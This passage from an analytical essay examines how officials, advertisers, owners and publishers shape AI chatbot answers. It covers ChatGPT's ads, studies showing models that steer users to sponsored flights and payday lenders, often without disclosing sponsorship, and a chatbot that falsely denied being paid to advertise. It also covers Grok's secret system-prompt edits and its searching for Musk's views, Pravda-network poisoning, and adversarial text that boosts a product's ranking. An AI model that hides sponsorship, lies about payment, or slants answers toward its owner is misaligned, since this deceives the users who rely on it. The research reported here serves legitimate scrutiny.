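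A chatbot user would find this even harder to show, because she can't see the answer she would have received if no official had complained. The company would know, but a company that wants federal contracts or fears an investigation has good reasons to comply quietly. Requiring governments to publish their requests to developers would help more than a right to sue, because outsiders could at least compare the chatbot's answers before and after a request.

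### The order on "truthful outputs"

The federal government has also used consumer protection law to put pressure on the states. Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order under which the Justice Department joined xAI's suit, singled out Colorado's law. The order also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to say how federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). The FTC had 90 days to do so (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026), but it published a proposal more than three months late, on 1 July 2026.

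The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may be deceiving customers if it steers its AI system towards an aim they don't know about and wouldn't reasonably expect. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC says this applies even if the company was obeying a state law. In its announcement, the FTC concludes that a state law like Colorado's must give way to the extent that it conflicts with the federal scheme.

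The FTC's proposal contains a good idea. A user who asks a factual question and gets an answer secretly slanted towards her state's political goals has lost something that free speech is meant to protect, and she has no way to find out. But the FTC would have to know what the answer would have been without the slant. The digital rights group EFF (2026) asked the agency to withdraw the proposal because it would make officials the judges of which outputs are accurate enough, which EFF considers a viewpoint-based restraint on speech.

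Colorado's law also fits the theory badly. A prediction that an applicant will fail to repay a loan may be accurate on average and still rest on where she lives. A lender that stops using such predictions changes how it makes decisions without telling anyone a falsehood. The FTC further weakens its case with its own exception, which accepts that a company may avoid deceiving people by describing its model's aims honestly. If so, a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by telling its customers what it had done, which would leave much less conflict for federal law to resolve.

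A policy statement can affect AI answers even if no court applies it. EFF warns that this statement's vagueness, and the presidential order that prompted it, would create the conditions for improper jawboning. An agency that can investigate any developer for "suppressing accuracy" doesn't need to name the answers it dislikes, because developers can guess them from the president's speeches.

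## How do owners and advertisers affect the answers?

Before they turned Google into a company, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page (1998) wrote in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". When they searched for "cellular phone" on their prototype, one of the top results was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that took money from phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to those companies.

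In 1998, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, worried more about hidden bias in search engines than about obvious bias. A search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and lower those of their competitors, and even experts would struggle to notice. Google started selling advertisements two years later.

An AI system can mix paid and unpaid content in the same paragraph, whereas a page of search results labels paid links and lists them beside unpaid ones. If a user asks how to sleep better and the answer mentions a brand of mattress, the sentence looks the same whether or not the manufacturer paid for it. Because of the payment, the system might also have left something out, such as a sentence saying that most people with insomnia don't need a new mattress. The user could detect the omission only if she knew what the system would have told her without the payment.

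### Advertisements below the answer

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in American adults on its free tier and its cheapest paid tier. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence the answers. The ads are labelled and separate from the reply. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads, but says advertisers never see the chats. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

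ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. By 21 October it covered 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. At first, OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, so the user who wanted the case for voter tests should have seen none. In August it began accepting some health and finance ads, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counts four rule changes since March.

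EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI separates ads from ChatGPT's answers. One system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads. A language model selects candidates, and an auction determines which ad appears and at what price. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. These steps all run on separate code from the system that writes the answer.

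If OpenAI has built it this way, a mattress company can't buy a sentence in the reply, but OpenAI still has its own interest in selling ads. Brin and Page noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline's name, and that the airline had bought an expensive ad on that search. With better results, the airline would not have needed the ad. Similarly, a reply that thoroughly compares meal kits gives the user less reason to click on the meal kit ad below it. There is no evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to be less thorough for this reason, but keeping the two pieces of software separate wouldn't prevent it.

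Google began showing advertisements in its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared the main companies' official policies in May 2026 and found that they were converging on labelled ads kept separate from the answer.

Anthropic took the opposite position in *Claude is a space to think*, promising that Claude will carry no ads, that advertisers will not influence its replies, and that it will not mention products for pay. Anthropic objects even to ads kept separate from the replies, because they would give it a reason to keep people chatting longer when the most useful conversation might be short. It also argues that advertising tends to expand once a company has revenue targets that depend on it. This is a convenient position for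 a company that earns its money from businesses and subscribers, and Anthropic leaves itself room to reconsider, promising only to explain its reasons. Its argument about expansion is still fair, and OpenAI's first eight months of running ads do little to weaken it.

### Do people notice, and do models resist?

Nobody outside these companies can easily test whether ads influence their answers, so researchers have built their own chatbots. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip or writing a cover letter. Some used a version without ads, while others used one that worked products into its replies, with or without a "sponsored" label modelled on Google's.

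About half of the participants who were shown the ad label didn't notice it. Participants who used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads rated its replies as more credible and helpful than did those who used it without ads. Some mistook the product links for references. One participant asked the chatbot whether it was paid to advertise, and it answered no. Another found that the chatbot had added a plug for the design tool Canva to her cover letter. Once participants learned about the ads, many called them manipulative.

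The study had only about 30 people in each group, too few to give precise rates. Its chatbot also advertised in every reply where a product was remotely relevant. A company whose chatbot advertised once a day would annoy people less and would probably be harder to catch.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged the models, but didn't order them, to favour certain airlines that paid the company commission. When the user asked for a flight, the model had two to choose from, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

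Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

When users asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten, usually without saying it was sponsored. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the better models at recommending cheap flights, but it also usually failed to disclose sponsorship, which can mislead users.

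*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time if the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The same request reduced the OpenAI models' rate from 53% to zero. The models could evidently identify which flight was better for the user.

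The table is a good trick for someone who suspects a sponsor. It did not solve the worst problem, which came up when users described being in financial distress and the system prompt promoted payday lenders. Both OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender or payday loans in all 200 replies, and the open-weight models did so in about 96%. (The researchers counted keywords, so a few of these replies may have been warnings.)

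This evidence shows that a company could make its model favour advertisers by adding a sentence or two to the system prompt. It doesn't show that ChatGPT does so, and OpenAI says it gives the answering model no such instruction. The essay *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* asks whether a model might one day slant a political answer towards a party that had paid. The mechanism would be the same, but a voter would have no signal like a product's price to alert her to the slant.

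### Grok and Elon Musk

Owners, unlike advertisers, don't have to pay to influence an answer. Grok is the best-documented case of an owner's influence because Elon Musk, who controls its developer, xAI, has strong political opinions and often comments publicly on Grok's answers.

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects, including baseball. Musk grew up in South Africa and had promoted the claim that white people there face genocide. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say who. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the replies 24 hours a day.

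Because of that promise, the public could read the next changes to Grok's instructions. In early July, after Musk had complained that Grok relied too much on established media, xAI instructed it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In the same days, it posted the insults that led Turkey to block some of its posts. xAI deleted posts, removed the line about political incorrectness and apologised. It blamed a separate code update, live for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist.

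People at xAI had written each of these instructions, though Musk had surely not asked for a chatbot that praised Hitler. The episode shows how badly an owner can misjudge the effect of a few words about tone.

Other changes had a more predictable effect. On 10 July Grok told a user that misinformation was among the biggest threats to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok instead named low birth rates, a concern he often raises. The *New York Times*, which reported this exchange, asked successive versions of Grok a set of political questions and found that by 11 July the changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

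That same week, users of the new Grok 4 noticed it looking up Musk's opinions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to do this. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI then instructed Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

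If that explanation is right, an owner can influence a model without anyone instructing it to obey him. A milder version of this may be common. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products. On average, the models placed their own makers' products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified, and OpenAI's models showed the strongest tendency. This small bias may come from training data containing many of a company's own announcements.

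### Is an owner's slant like a newspaper's?

Newspaper owners have long used their papers to push their opinions, and the law lets them. A reader who buys a conservative paper for its conservative editorials has no complaint. If Musk wants Grok to express concern about birth rates, he seems entitled to the same freedom. He has a better claim to it than most developers, because the usual objection to treating a model's answer as the company's speech is that nobody at the company meant it, and Musk would have meant this one. A law against instructing Grok to mention birth rates would restrict his expression and require officials to decide which political instructions were acceptable.

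Whether the owner wrongs his users depends on what he has told them. xAI advertises Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". Someone who relies on that description and gets the owner's opinions has been misled, roughly as a newspaper's readers would be if its owner changed the weather forecast to suit his views on climate policy.

Musk could answer that he is removing a slant rather than adding one. Tests often place leading models on the left, and an owner who sincerely believes his product is biased may try to correct it. But a company can announce a correction. xAI published its instruction to distrust the media, so users who disagreed with it could discount Grok's answers or go elsewhere. The May instruction was secret, and xAI disowned it as soon as people noticed, so the company could hardly defend the replies as its editorial line.

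A newspaper proprietor who wants to run a false story has to get it past reporters and editors. By xAI's account, one person changed Grok's replies in the middle of the night. The public found out only because the result was clumsy and Grok was replying publicly on X. In private chats, a well-written instruction to slightly favor one party might go unnoticed for months. Secrecy is therefore a more serious fault in an answer system than in a newspaper, even if the slant is the same.

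### Caution and the names ChatGPT wouldn't write

Fear of embarrassment also affects the answers. In 2024 Google restricted Gemini from answering questions about elections, including basic ones about candidates. It did so just after an embarrassing month in which Gemini's image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Refusing a question about a candidate does a company almost no harm and avoids the risk of an absurd answer that could stay in the news for a week.

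Late in 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply when it was about to write certain names. OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged one of them, David Mayer. Others belonged to people with a grievance. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when in fact he had helped expose it. ChatGPT had also falsely accused the law professor Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment. The evidence linking the complaints to the blocks is circumstantial, but it's hard to think of another reason for blocking these people's names. Blocking Hood's name kept ChatGPT from repeating the libel, but also from telling users that he was a whistleblower.

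Advertisers can add to this caution, because they don't like their brands to appear beside disturbing material. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) says the company is developing new ways to understand "brand suitability". A company can easily satisfy advertisers by giving the answer without an ad, as long as it can afford conversations that earn nothing. If most of its income came from ads, it would have some reason to train a model to steer people away from war and politics and towards subjects such as recipes.

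### Writing pages for models to read

People with no connection to a developer can also change its system's answers by publishing pages that the model is later trained on or finds when it searches the web.

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. By one estimate, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet it has few human readers, so researchers suspect it is aimed at search engines and AI models. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread and found that they repeated those claims 33% of the time.

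A later, more reassuring study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots. It found that 5% of replies repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually to answer narrow questions that better sources hadn't covered. NewsGuard picked claims it knew the network was pushing, so both results could be right. Users are unlikely to get the network's version when they ask an ordinary question about the war in Ukraine, but the chance is much higher if they ask about a rumour that only the network has reported.

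Businesses do the same thing for money. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, who named the practice "generative engine optimisation", found that adding quotations, statistics and citations to a page could make it up to 40% more visible in composed answers. Much of this is harmless, since a page with better evidence deserves more attention. Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju tested a less innocent method, adding a string of seemingly meaningless text to the product page of a fictional coffee machine. A model that had rarely recommended the machine then began to rank it first.

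Publishing a web page is ordinary free expression, even if the author hopes a machine will read it. The fault lies with a system that counts 150 copies of a claim as 150 independent sources. Developers can fix that by checking where claims come from and giving less weight to copies. But they then have to decide which sources to trust, which gives an owner another way to influence the answers. In a system prompt, an instruction to ignore the Pravda network looks much like one to ignore the *New York Times*.

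### Labels, walls, published prompts and audits

Labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising, but they work less well in a conversation. Tang and colleagues found that far more people asked the chatbot about the ads than clicked on the label. A better rule would put the disclosure in the sentence that recommends the product and require the system to answer truthfully when a user asks whether anyone paid for the recommendation.

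Keeping ads out of the reply altogether is better still, because users then don't need to notice anything. But they have to trust the company when it says it has kept the ads out.

Publishing Grok's system prompts helped because anyone could see the line about political incorrectness and watch xAI remove it. But the prompts didn't show everything that shaped Grok's answers. xAI blamed the worst replies on instructions added by a separate piece of code, and Grok 4 consulted Musk's posts without any instruction to do so. A published prompt also reveals nothing about post-training, where a more patient owner could build in the same slant. Publishing prompts is still worthwhile because it takes the company little effort and exposes the quickest method of interference.

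Outside audits could cover some of what the prompts miss. An auditor might ask ChatGPT for product advice on a tier with ads and on one without, then check whether the tier with ads recommends advertisers more often. Different tiers may run different models, so OpenAI would have to help with the comparison. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) uses a large-scale analysis to examine who sees the ads.

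Audits can also go wrong without anyone noticing. When Maier and colleagues first measured how often models concealed a sponsorship, they got 3%, although the original study had found about 96%. The grading model's input included the other models' private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, so it counted the sponsorships as disclosed to the user. If an auditor publishes only a score, without the code and replies behind it, a similar error could clear a company whose model hides sponsorships from nearly all users.

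### Why the state may do more about advertising

Officials enforcing a law that required political balance would have to judge opinions, but to enforce a law requiring a company to disclose that an airline paid for a recommendation, they would only have to establish whether the airline paid. Users would still get every argument they would have had without the disclosure law. Officials also usually have less to gain from controlling what people hear about flights than from controlling what they hear about the government.

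Existing law reflects this difference. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that Ohio could require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" terms to disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs. Wu, Liu and colleagues note that American regulators may treat a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but depends on payment. EU law prohibits companies from paying for promotion in editorial content without making the payment clear to readers.

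Rules on commercial speech can go beyond requiring disclosure. A legislature could try to ban answer systems from promoting payday loans to people who have just said they can't pay their rent. In the US, the law would have to pass the test for restrictions on commercial speech, and it might well pass. But a law that banned answer systems from recommending a political party to frightened voters would be censorship.

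These rules don't apply to everything a profitable company publishes. Commercial speech is mainly speech that proposes a transaction, so a newspaper's editorials don't count, even though the paper is sold for profit. Likewise, the essay on voter tests doesn't become an advertisement because OpenAI sells ads elsewhere in ChatGPT. But the rules can apply to a company's claims about its own product. An investigator with access to OpenAI's systems could check the claim "Ads do not influence the answers", and a regulator could penalise OpenAI if it were false. "Maximally truth-seeking" is so vague that a regulator who tried to enforce it would have to decide what the truth was, as Missouri's attorney general came close to doing with his complaint about the ranking of presidents.

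If a political party paid for a favourable answer, the state could probably require a label there too. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld the rule that those who pay for election advertisements must identify themselves. A label requirement for paid answers would not affect Musk, who can change Grok's politics without anyone paying for it.
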